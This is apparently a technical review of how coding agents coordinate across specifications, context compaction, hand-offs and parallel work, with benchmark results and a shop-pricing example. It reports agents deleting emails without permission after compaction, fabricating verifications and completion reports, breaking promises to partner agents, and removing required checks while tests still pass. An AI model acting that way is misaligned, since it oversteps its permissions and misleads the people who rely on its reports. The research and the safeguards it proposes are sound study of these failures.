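One objection is that the experiment created the disagreement by telling the agents to make opposite choices. Chacón Sartori replies that real agents also come with different instructions and habits. He also concludes that his instructions did not cause the gap, because it persisted when both agents had the same setup code, averaging 15.7 points over the four specifications. But one agent was still told to prefer lists and the other dictionaries. He never ran a pair without these instructions, and two copies of one model with the same prompt might often choose the same structure. The pairs also ran with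 more randomness than the single agent. So 30 points is a poor estimate of the gap an ordinary split would produce. The evidence that detailed specifications help is more convincing, because the detail helped even agents with opposite instructions.

Chacón Sartori also tested whether a third agent could repair the damage. Pairs wrote code for 53 tasks from the barest specification, and a merging agent then combined each pair's work. When the merging agent had the same specification, its classes passed 52.7% of the tests. Adding a report that listed the conflicts between the two halves left the result at 52.7%. With the full specification and no report, its classes passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent's 88.3%.

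The report could not help much because it identified conflicts but not which version was correct. In one task, a class that stores students' grades, it correctly identified that one agent kept the scores in a list and the other in a dictionary, but the merging agent still could not tell which one the tests required. The full specification called for the dictionary. Adding the report to the full specification lowered the average to 82.3%, perhaps because it drew attention to small repairs, though with only 53 tasks the drop may be due to chance.

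The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because a merging agent with the full specification can ignore both drafts and rewrite the class. Rewriting works for a class of a few functions, but not for a project too large to fit in one context. The drafts may also have been unusually bad. In the grades example, both agents named the class "Unknown" and used parameters that didn't match the specification, as if they had never received it. This could explain why directly joined drafts passed no tests in this experiment, compared with 24.6% in the main one.

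The conflict reports came from a program that compares the structure of the two halves without running them. With the least detailed specification, 97% of the tasks it flagged failed, but across all four versions of the specification it missed 37% of the failures. It would also miss the shop's mistake, since cents and dollars are both plain numbers.

### Finding every part that a change affects

Before an orchestrator can specify the interfaces, it has to know which parts of the program the work will affect. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lolbench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks from 29 large existing projects, including the programming language Python and the server management system Kubernetes. In each task, an agent receives a proposal of about 5,000 words that human developers wrote before they made a change, and it has to make that change itself. The programs average 2.4 million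 lines, and the developers' own solutions changed an average of 65 files.

Peng and colleagues ran 28 agents, which combined six models with five sets of tools. The best completed 14% of the tasks, a figure Claude Opus 5 reached with two of the tool sets. With one of those, Claude Code, it also passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour, so much of the new code worked even though most tasks were not completed.

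Agents failed most often because they changed some of the necessary modules and missed others. On average, this caused about a third of the failures that Peng and colleagues could analyse. All but one of the agents edited between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the human developers had changed. Peng and colleagues treated the developers' solution as the standard, so some of the files counted as missed may not have needed changes under a different but valid design.

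They then gave three agents a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the developers' finished solution:

| Agent | Tasks completed from the proposal | Tasks completed with the added guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

An orchestrator would have to work out this guidance in advance, so it would probably gain less than 16 to 22 points. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the file list from that of the interface descriptions. These agents worked alone and could search the entire repository. A worker that receives only one piece of the task has even less reason to look for the other modules.

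### Putting dependent tasks in order

If one task needs the result of another, the simplest solution is to wait. Geng and Neubig's orchestrator builds a graph of the dependencies between parts and assigns a task only when everything it depends on is in the shared code. Files that depend on each other go to the same worker. For the Python libraries, the orchestrator builds the graph from the import statements between files and from the files that each test uses.

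The graph also helps the orchestrator decide what to do first. In one run on a library called minitorch, the orchestrator never assigned a file that many tests needed, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests, compared with 34.3% in another run where it did assign that file. But imports don't show every dependency. If the shop's order parser saved prices in a database and the invoice module read them from there, neither file would need to import the other.

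*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a planner that lets agents work on some dependent tasks in parallel. Each task comes with a list of the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. The planner puts tasks that change the same file into separate batches. If one task changes an interface that another relies on, both agents can work at the same time, but the planner merges the interface change first. The agent that relies on the interface receives a description of the new version and writes its code to match.

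Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this planner with no coordination and with a system that warns agents about one another's edits. The uncoordinated agents produced a working result in one of nine simulated scenarios, the warned agents in four, and the planned agents in all nine. The three groups had 13, 12 and 0 merge conflicts, respectively. The design nearly guarantees these results, because the simulated agents followed a script and Muku had listed the files correctly by hand.

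The test with real agents closely resembles the shop example. One agent changed an invoice field from dollars to whole cents and renamed it, while another wrote code to add up invoices. Git merged the two changes without a conflict, but the total was wrong unless the second agent had allowed for the new field.

| Model | No coordination | Warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
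| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The second agent learned from the warning only that a teammate might be editing something, while the plan included the exact change. Muku acknowledges that the test does not separate the effects of early scheduling and better information. An agent that knows the new name and unit can write correct code whatever the merge order, so the description of the change probably accounts for most of the plan's advantage.

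In five runs with Opus 4.8 on a different task, the agents also didn't edit any files that the plan had put off limits. That task was simple, and agents might edit such files more often where the boundaries are less obvious.

### A contract for the shop's prices

A contract is a written statement of an interface that both sides must satisfy. If the shop's agents don't use a money module, the order parser and the invoice module need a contract like this one:

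| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Types | The parser returns a list of items. Each has an `item_id` (text), a `quantity` (a whole number, at least 1) and a `unit_price_cents` (a whole number, at least 0). |
| Units | The price is in US cents, for one unit of the item, before tax. |
| Rounding | The parser rejects any price with a fraction of a cent. The invoice module calculates tax on the whole order and rounds it once, to the nearest cent. Half a cent rounds up. |
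| Missing values | A free item has a price of 0. A missing price is an error. |
| Errors | If any line is invalid, the parser raises `OrderError` with the line number and returns no items. The invoice module then prints nothing for that order. |
| Ordering | The parser returns the complete order in one call. The items can be in any order. |
| Changes | Only the orchestrator may change the contract. A worker that finds a problem reports it and waits for a new version. Changes to both modules go into a release together. |
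| Example | A customer buys three items at $19.99 each, with 8.875% tax. The parser returns a quantity of 3 and a price of 1999. The invoice shows $59.97, tax of $5.32 and a total of $65.29. |

The rounding rule matters even when both agents use cents. If the invoice module rounded the tax on each item separately, the customer would pay $5.31 in tax instead of $5.32. Unless the contract specifies when to round, an agent that writes the shop's tax report could reasonably choose the other method, and the totals would not match.

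The example is there because the Sonnet pairs in Chacón Sartori's experiment did 15 points worse without examples. Both of the shop's agents can also use the same example in their tests, which would have exposed their original mistake.

The order of the items is deliberately left out of the contract. Parnas admitted that he made a design error in his own index program by specifying the order of the shifted lines, although no other module needed it. That ruled out some simpler designs, such as producing the lines in alphabetical order from the start. A contract should specify everything other modules rely on and leave the rest to the module's author.

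Putting the unit in the field's name helps a worker that sees the field but not the contract. In a language with strict types, the agents could also define a separate type for cents, so that the compiler rejects an amount in dollars.

A contract can't cover a dependency that its author doesn't know about. This may be one reason the AT&T programmers rarely chose formal specifications as the best way to prevent interface faults. Before assigning the work, the orchestrator should search the repository for everything that reads or writes a price, including database tables and exported files, and give the contract to every agent whose task involves any of them.

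## Passing unfinished work from one context to the next

Building a single part of a program can take more than one context. Whoever continues the work has only what the previous context left behind, whether a new agent takes over, the same agent starts a new session, or compaction replaces a session's history with a summary. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding sessions, found compaction in 9.7% of them. The sessions with compaction averaged 3.7 compactions each, and about 1% of them had 33 or more.

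### What survives and what is lost

Files, commits, tests and notes survive because they are on disk. They show what an agent did, but often not why, which options it rejected, or which unrecorded requirements it was following. Suppose the agent writing the shop's invoice module first rounds the tax on each item, finds that the totals don't match the tax report, and switches to rounding once per order. The finished code rounds once and contains no trace of the first attempt. A later agent that wants to print the tax beside each item could easily switch back to rounding each item.

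*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) traces the loss of one such decision. An agent using the small open model Qwen3.8-27B had to find out why text copied from a terminal program contained stray line breaks. It worked out that an add-on could intercept the program's copy function and chose that solution, but stated the decision only in its reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts. Compaction happened before the agent started writing the add-on. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that nothing could intercept the copy function.

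Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing what the agent had to work from:

| What the agent had | Runs that kept the chosen approach |
|---|---|
| The full history, without compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Its own messages word for word, a list of its actions, and a tool to search the old history | 24 of 35 |
| A shortened digest and a search tool | 12 of 35 |
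| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

The model that wrote the summaries had no access to the agent's reasoning, so its input did not include the decision. Of its 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that an add-on could not reach the copy function. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries described the work as a finished investigation, and no run kept the approach. The experiment covers one decision in one session, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the best-scoring compaction method themselves, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. It does show that compaction can make an agent reopen a question it had already settled, even when every file is still there.

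### Automatic summaries

Most coding tools rely on summaries written by a model for compaction. OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that only Google's Gemini CLI checks its own summaries.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what the summaries leave out. In one of its benchmarks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The rules appeared once, in the first message. Although the summarising prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist, the summaries lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after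 the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

This loss may not show up in test scores. More frequent compaction made no measurable difference to the performance of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Salle and colleagues attribute to the agents' ability to reread their own files. They also examined 44 real sessions in which people gave agents instructions. The next summary omitted 19% of the users' constraints overall: 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

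A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. In the benchmark runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the summaries could not have caused it to start. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence of harm in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and the summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those.

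In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other compaction methods kept only 17% of constraints on average, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' real sessions. The lower figure comes mainly from tests that used small open models and inserted each constraint as a single sentence into a long history. Many of these histories were stitched together from unrelated conversations. Constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks were kept somewhat more often, but no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

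Storing constraints separately and attaching them to each summary raised the share of constraints that survived compaction to above 90%. Repeating the instruction after compaction was less reliable. Even with this reminder, the email agent deleted messages without permission in 13 of 100 sessions, so a reminder cannot replace withholding the agent's ability to delete.

### Progress files

A progress file contains the agent's notes on finished work, next steps and known problems. Unlike a summary, the file stays on disk word for word. But the agent can leave things out, later changes can make the notes wrong, and the next agent may never open the file.

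More complete notes do not necessarily help. Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

An agent may need to be told what is missing before it looks in the right place. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, agents that were told what compaction had removed searched the old history 37 times. Eight of those searches were about the design or earlier decisions, and six of the eight returned the original plan. Agents with the same search tool but no guidance also made 37 searches, none of them about the design. The unguided agents kept the chosen approach in 20 of 35 runs, compared with 24 for the guided agents, a difference that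 could be due to chance.

Notes can also make a guess look like a fact. Several of Woolford and Suzuki's agents repeated the summary's false conclusion about the copy function as if they had confirmed it themselves. Agents using the best-scoring method were told to treat earlier statements as claims that might need checking, and they often checked them. A progress file can encourage the same checking by giving the command and result behind each finding and marking everything else as an assumption.

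### Structured project state

Structured project state divides the notes into fixed records and prompts the agent to update and use them. In Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, the agent keeps four records:

- the current problem and the agent's best explanation of it
- a log of findings, edits, test results and decisions
- connections between the code and its callers, tests and documentation
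- approaches that have repeatedly failed

The system uses fixed rules to assemble a short working brief from these records, so no model rewrites the history. Before the agent changes an interface or deletes a source file, the system searches for code that may depend on it. If the agent shows signs of being stuck, such as reading the same file repeatedly, a separate session can review the whole log and add suggestions to the brief.

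Zou and colleagues compared Claude Code with and without StateHarness, using Claude Sonnet 5 throughout. RefactorBench contains chains of refactoring tasks, which restructure code without changing what it does. Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench contains long command-line tasks, and ChainSWE contains series of related bugs.

| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
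| RefactorBench: checks passed on related imports, calls and documentation | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench: average reward on five tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: previously passing tests broken | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE: leftover consistency problems | 60 | 43 |
| ChainSWE: average time | 300 seconds | 383 seconds |

The percentages for completed chains match 5 and 6 out of 17, so that gain may amount to one chain. The improvement in related imports and documentation is more convincing, because the records are meant to help the agent remember what else needs attention. Broken tests increased, so the records did not prevent new damage. Each agent on ChainSWE worked in one continuous run, so the result does not show how useful the records would be to an agent starting fresh.

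A record is also useless if the agent does not act on it. In one task, the agent noted that its compression results missed the targets and that further adjustment might be needed, then stopped without making any.

### Mistakes that survive the hand-off

Defects carry over from one context to the next with the rest of the code. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how defects accumulate over successive tasks. They divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as upgrading a library. In the continuous setting, an agent worked through a project's milestones, building on its own earlier code. In the independent setting, it started each milestone from a correct copy of the repository.

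The score combines recall, the share of required new tests that pass, with precision, which falls as the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that fixes 8 of 10 required tests but breaks 27 others has a recall of 0.80, a precision of 9/36 = 0.25 and a score of 0.38.

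Agents scored over 80% on independent milestones, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. No agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones in that setting. On the machine learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but damage to existing ones built up. Newer models have replaced these, so these scores are not an upper limit for current models.

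Agents in the continuous setting had to cope with faulty code as well as compaction, and one early mistake could make tests fail in many later milestones, so the drop does not measure forgetting alone. For Opus 4.6, the most common root cause was faulty logic in the right place, accounting for about 57% of recorded error events.

A requirement can disappear without any test failing, as happened in one case from the command shell nushell. The specification required an error when a `break` or `continue` command appeared outside a loop, with the function `is_in_loop()` to check for this. The agent deleted the function, removed the checks that used it and suppressed the error throughout a class of code. The tests still passed because another function happened to catch the mistake. An agent that took over at that point would find passing tests and no sign that anything was missing.

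In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, and find the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from their main source, this mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

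In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of those runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, never mentioned it in 41, and never saw it in 1. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the failed one. In 10 runs the mistake was a bad hand-off, usually a garbled or substituted task description that a manager agent gave its team.

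Claude made the annotations, and Wang, Wen and colleagues report checking by hand only the 11 that placed the mistake later than an existing human label did. In 52 of the 88 runs, Claude's choice fell within one step of the human label. Every run failed, so the sample also can't be used to estimate how often agents catch such mistakes and recover. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks, all reviewed by human annotators. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of it until about step 16. The models were older, but the delay matters for hand-offs because an agent can summarise its work and pass it on before anyone could notice the error from outside. The next agent should therefore compare the plan with the original request,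 since the latest summary may already contain the mistake.

### Typical failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| A constraint drops out of the summary | The notes list goals and next steps but no prohibitions, or the first edits after a hand-off touch something the user had put off limits |
| An agent writes an existing function again | Two functions take the same inputs and return the same results, and a later repair changes only one |
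| A temporary workaround becomes part of the design | A "FIXME" comment remains after its reason has gone, or new code starts to rely on the workaround |
| The notes mark unfinished work as done | The entry gives no test result, command or commit, or the function returns a fixed value |

A new agent is likely to duplicate existing code when it does not know what to search for. Suppose the shop already has a function called `to_minor_units` that turns "$19.99" into 1999. A later agent searches for "parse price", finds nothing and writes its own function. Both work until someone changes how one of them handles a missing price and leaves the other unchanged.

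In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) measured how similar new functions were to existing ones in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They converted each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then compared every new function with those already in the project. A pull request's redundancy score was the highest similarity between any of its new functions and an existing one. The average score was 0.2867 for agents' pull requests and 0.1532 for people's.

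The comparison covers only one project, and a high similarity score does not prove that a function was unnecessary. A pull request with more new functions also has more chances of a high score. In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments on agents' work were more often neutral or positive in tone than those on people's work. Huang and colleagues suspect that reviewers overlook duplication because the code looks plausible, but they measured emotion in the comments and did not test whether reviewers had noticed the duplication.

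Workarounds are hard to recognise because the code still works. In another nushell milestone, the human developers changed seven files, removing old workarounds and merging duplicate code. The agent changed two files and left the workarounds and 35 lines of duplicate logic in place. Both versions passed all the tests for the new behaviour. Cursor's browser had the same potential problem with QuickJS, which an agent added as a temporary substitute. Unless a note marks it as temporary, the next agent has little reason to replace it.

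False reports of completion can start with a check that never happened. In 25 of the 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the failure to something an agent had made up, such as a fact, a search result or a verification. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Overlooking a check that did happen is usually less harmful. One of Woolford and Suzuki's agents recovered part of its history and wrongly concluded that it had never verified an earlier result. At worst, an agent that makes this mistake repeats the check.

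### How long a constraint lasts

Suppose each hand-off has a 0.98 probability of preserving the shop's rule of rounding tax once per order. The probability that the rule survives *n* hand-offs is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.82 after 10 and 0.36 after 50. From the 35th hand-off onwards, the rule is more likely lost than not. With ten such rules, an average of 3.6 would remain after 50 hand-offs.

The calculation assumes that each hand-off independently carries the same 2% risk of losing a given rule, and that no agent recovers a lost rule. In practice some rules are easier to lose than others. If half the rules always survived and the other half had a 4% risk of being lost at each hand-off, the average risk at the first hand-off would still be 2%, but 56% of the rules would last through 50 hand-offs.

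Salle and colleagues' measurements also depart from the simple formula. The first compaction lost about 31% of the rules. If each later compaction independently lost the same share, an average of 0.08 of the three rules would remain after the tenth, but the measured figure was 1.07. Differences between models probably explain much of the gap, since some lost nearly every rule at once and others kept most of them. Assuming independence therefore overstates the long-run loss here, but a survival rate of 0.98 per hand-off is more optimistic than any of the measured averages.

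With a permanent test, agents no longer need to keep the rule in their notes. The shop's test could use the example order from the contract. If an agent forgets the rule and rounds each item separately, the order's tax comes out a cent too low and the test fails, with an error message that can restate the rule.

Suppose the test catches 90% of the ways an agent might break the rule. After 50 hand-offs, the probability that the notes have lost the rule and the test would miss a violation is 0.64 × 0.10, or about 6%. The 10% stays the same across hand-offs because the test misses the same violations each time. But an agent might also delete or weaken the test, and that risk compounds. At 0.1% per hand-off, there is about a 5% chance of this happening within 50 hand-offs, so it is safer to keep the test where the agents cannot edit it.

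The test also has to check the actual requirement. The nushell tests checked that the error appeared, but a test that called `is_in_loop()` directly would have failed as soon as the agent deleted that function.

### Hand-off checklist

| Step | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Keep the user's constraints word for word in a separate file and load it into every new context. | Summaries dropped rules even when the prompt asked for them. |
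| Write a permanent test for each constraint that a test can check, and stop agents from editing it. | An agent deleted `is_in_loop()` and the tests still passed. |
| Use permissions to block forbidden actions. | The email agent deleted messages even after a reminder. |
| Record each important decision, the reason for it and the options rejected. | Agents reopened the settled question about the copy function. |
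| Accept "done" only with a command and its result, and label everything else as an assumption. | Agents reported checks they had not made. |
| List each workaround with the condition for removing it. | An agent left nushell's old workarounds in place. |
| Before writing a function, search for existing code by what it does as well as by name. | Agents' pull requests had higher redundancy scores than people's. |
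| Keep a list of unfinished work, and do not let the agent stop while an item is open without a stated reason. | An agent recorded missed compression targets and stopped anyway. |
| Have the new agent compare the plan with the original request. | Managers passed on garbled tasks, and early mistakes stayed in the plan. |
| Run the full test suite before the new agent makes any changes. | Damage from earlier milestones carried over into later ones. |

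## What goes wrong when agents work in parallel

Agents that work at the same time start from the same copy of the repository and usually can't see one another's changes until someone combines them, whereas an agent that takes over finished work can read the code it inherits. In 2026 several research groups measured the problems this causes, mostly by giving two agents separate tasks in the same code and testing the combined result.

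### The first measurement

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) made the first controlled comparison. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features, and each agent sees only its own. In one task, one agent changes how a program saves images while the other adds backups to the same process. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests. But in 77.3% of the tasks, their separate solutions for the two features conflict.

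The two agents worked in separate copies of the repository and could send each other messages, which appeared in the recipient's next prompt. A program then merged their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed about 25% of the tasks. A single agent assigned both features succeeded roughly twice as often.

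Messages between agents took up as much as 20% of their steps and reduced merge conflicts, but had no measurable effect on success. The agents mostly used the messages to agree on who would edit which lines. In one failed run, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

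| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | An agent heard what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's code would not exist | 42% |
| Broken commitments | An agent did not do what it had promised, or made a claim its partner could not check | 32% |
| Poor communication | An agent left out information or did not answer a question | 26% |

In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported doing so, but the merged code did not contain it. The partner could not verify the report because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes another exchange, in which an agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section anyway, including the first agent's part.

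The loss is not always as large with models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescored published runs of GPT-5.5 on all 652 tasks. One agent completed 55.5% of them, two equal agents 50.5%, and a team with a lead agent 61.8%. The equal agents could also pull each other's changes through Git, so the model is not the only difference from the January results.

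CooperBench (2026), the project's own report on GPT-5.5, found that access to each other's code caused a new problem in some pairs, which pulled each other's work until both agents had the same patch, with only one of the two features. The team with a lead avoided most of these losses, but in 87% of its remaining failures, the lead broke the integration or left it incomplete.

Du and colleagues also consider 183 of the 652 tasks faulty, usually because the tests require something the description leaves open or doesn't mention. For example, one description names a parameter `compress`, but the test uses `compression`. Without those tasks, the GPT-5.5 scores rise to 66.3%, 59.1% and 74.4%, listed in the same order as before. Equal agents still score lowest, so faulty tests don't explain why they did worst.

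### When two requests meet in the same code

CooperBench's agents knew they had a teammate. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different developers and may not know about each other. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests from 11 open-source projects. One request in each pair comes from an existing benchmark, and the researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other. The researchers checked every pair by hand.

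In the 70 complementary pairs, the two changes have to share an interface. One pair comes from Vuls, a program that looks for security weaknesses. One agent has to make Vuls recognise a type of network switch, and the other has to choose the right software labels for whatever hardware Vuls recognises. Neither change passes the integration test alone.

In the 85 pairs labeled contradictory, both changes rewrite the same code, but the requests do not contradict each other. One pair concerns a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a name is valid. The first request asks for stricter rules on characters and reserved words, and the second asks for an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. A function of about a dozen lines can do both. When Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel, one rewrote the body of the function without the option, and the other added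 the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no automatic combination of the two passed both sets of tests.

Mediratta and colleagues compared several arrangements. Cost is the weighted number of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) relative to one agent doing both tasks. These are the results for Opus 4.8:

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Cost | Complementary pairs solved | Cost |
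|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One agent, then the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messages at checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
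| Parallel, with messages and the partner's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Opus 4.8 attempted only 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs, so chance could explain the differences among the first three rows, but not the fall from 62% to 16%. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, which attempted all 155 pairs, had a similar drop on average, from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

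A single hand-off recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost. The second agent only had to start from the first agent's finished files, without seeing the first agent's request. In the Ansible example, the second agent added the dotted names to the stricter function, and both sets of tests passed. Letting each agent take a second turn raised the cost considerably without a clear gain. The order can also matter. With the open-weight models, the agents solved 60% of the contradictory pairs in one order and 46% in the reverse order.

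A hand-off makes the second agent wait until the first has finished, which is tolerable for two agents but would defeat the purpose of using a hundred. The orchestrator's result doesn't show that parallel work is safe under supervision, because the orchestrator was free to run its subagents one after the other. With the open-weight models, the orchestrator did worse than a single agent, solving 46% of the contradictory pairs and 59% of the complementary ones.

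The problem persisted in another condition, where each parallel agent could run the real tests for its own request. With Opus 4.8, each agent's change passed its own tests in 98% of the contradictory pairs, but the combined code passed in only 38%. So in at least 58% of the pairs, both changes passed their own tests but the combined code failed. A single agent with both sets of tests solved 98% of the pairs.

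These figures depend partly on how the researchers combined the changes. They tried three methods and counted a pair as solved if any of them worked. The most sophisticated method used a half-billion-parameter model, very small by current standards. A capable agent given both requests might repair many of the contradictory pairs, so 16% is a poor estimate of what a project with a good merging step would achieve.

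### What messages recovered

The best messaging setup gave each Opus 4.8 agent its own inbox and told it to announce every intended change and read its partner's plans before continuing. This raised success from 16% to 32% on contradictory pairs and from 57% to 77% on complementary ones, though the second gain could be due to chance. It closed about a third of the gap with the single agent on contradictory pairs and two thirds on complementary pairs. On contradictory pairs, it also used almost twice as many tokens as agents that were unaware of each other.

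The content of the messages was mostly good. The agents discussed the code their tasks shared in 88% of the contradictory conversations and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. In the complementary conversations, the figures were 76% and 74%. Khatua and colleagues had found many vague and inaccurate messages, so newer models may write better ones.

However, the agents often read the messages too late. They had to run a command to see new ones, and they mostly did so at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Delivering messages automatically would fix this, but probably not the whole problem. CooperBench did so, and its agents still did no better than agents without messages.

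Agreements didn't reliably prevent collisions. On contradictory pairs, 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs succeeded. In some runs, both agents wrote the design they had agreed on, but with different variable names or quotation marks. In others, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code.

Success rose to 56% and 83% when each agent also received its partner's request. In 85% of the contradictory conversations, the agents then named an owner for the disputed code, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, but there were only about seven runs without one. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which is effectively the same as using a single agent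 but costs more. An orchestrator can name the owner before the agents start.

### Why edit history increased overwriting

In some hand-offs, the second agent could see only the current files, while in others it could also read the Git history of the first agent's changes. Agents with access to the history were worse at preserving each other's work, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected it to help.

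A hand-off counted as an overwrite if the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had just added. With the history available, overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Among runs where the agents took several turns, the share in which one agent restored work the other had removed rose from 15% to 39%.

The transcripts suggest a reason. Git shows which lines another agent added, but not which request they were meant to satisfy. The second agent compared the lines with its own request, found they did not fit, and replaced them, treating them as a failed attempt at its own task. Without the history, the same lines looked like ordinary existing code, and agents sometimes built on them. Git also made it easy to restore an earlier version. Agents used its restore commands in 31% of the restorations when they had the history and in 7% when they did not.

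Overwriting mainly harmed the first agent's work. Its request passed in 37% of the runs with an overwrite and 73% of those without, while the second agent's success rate hardly changed. Even so, the history had only a small effect on overall success. On contradictory pairs, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 54% to 50%, which could be due to chance, and the open-weight models' rate fell from 60% to 53%.

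The obvious remedy is to state the purpose of a change in its commit message. A message such as "Reject non-ASCII names, as request 12 requires; keep this behaviour" would give the second agent a reason to leave the lines alone. Mediratta and colleagues did not test this remedy, but it addresses the misunderstanding they observed.

### Which failures stay hidden

Contradictory pairs failed more often, but their failures were easier to notice. In 58% of Opus 4.8's parallel failures on these pairs, both changes passed their own tests but no combination passed the joint tests. Git reported a merge conflict in 98% of those cases. In most of the other failures, at least one change failed its own tests.

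Failures were harder to notice in complementary pairs. In 53% of these failures, Git merged the changes without a conflict, but the two halves didn't match in a name, a function's parameters or the shape of the data. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that treats the result as a dictionary, much as Chacón Sartori's pairs did when he gave them opposite instructions.

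If these shares also hold for agents that are unaware of each other, about 23% of complementary pairs would merge cleanly and then fail because of such a mismatch (0.43 × 0.53). Only about 1% of contradictory pairs would pass their separate tests, merge cleanly and then fail (0.84 × 0.58 × 0.02). A project that counted merge conflicts to find its riskiest boundaries would pick the wrong ones.

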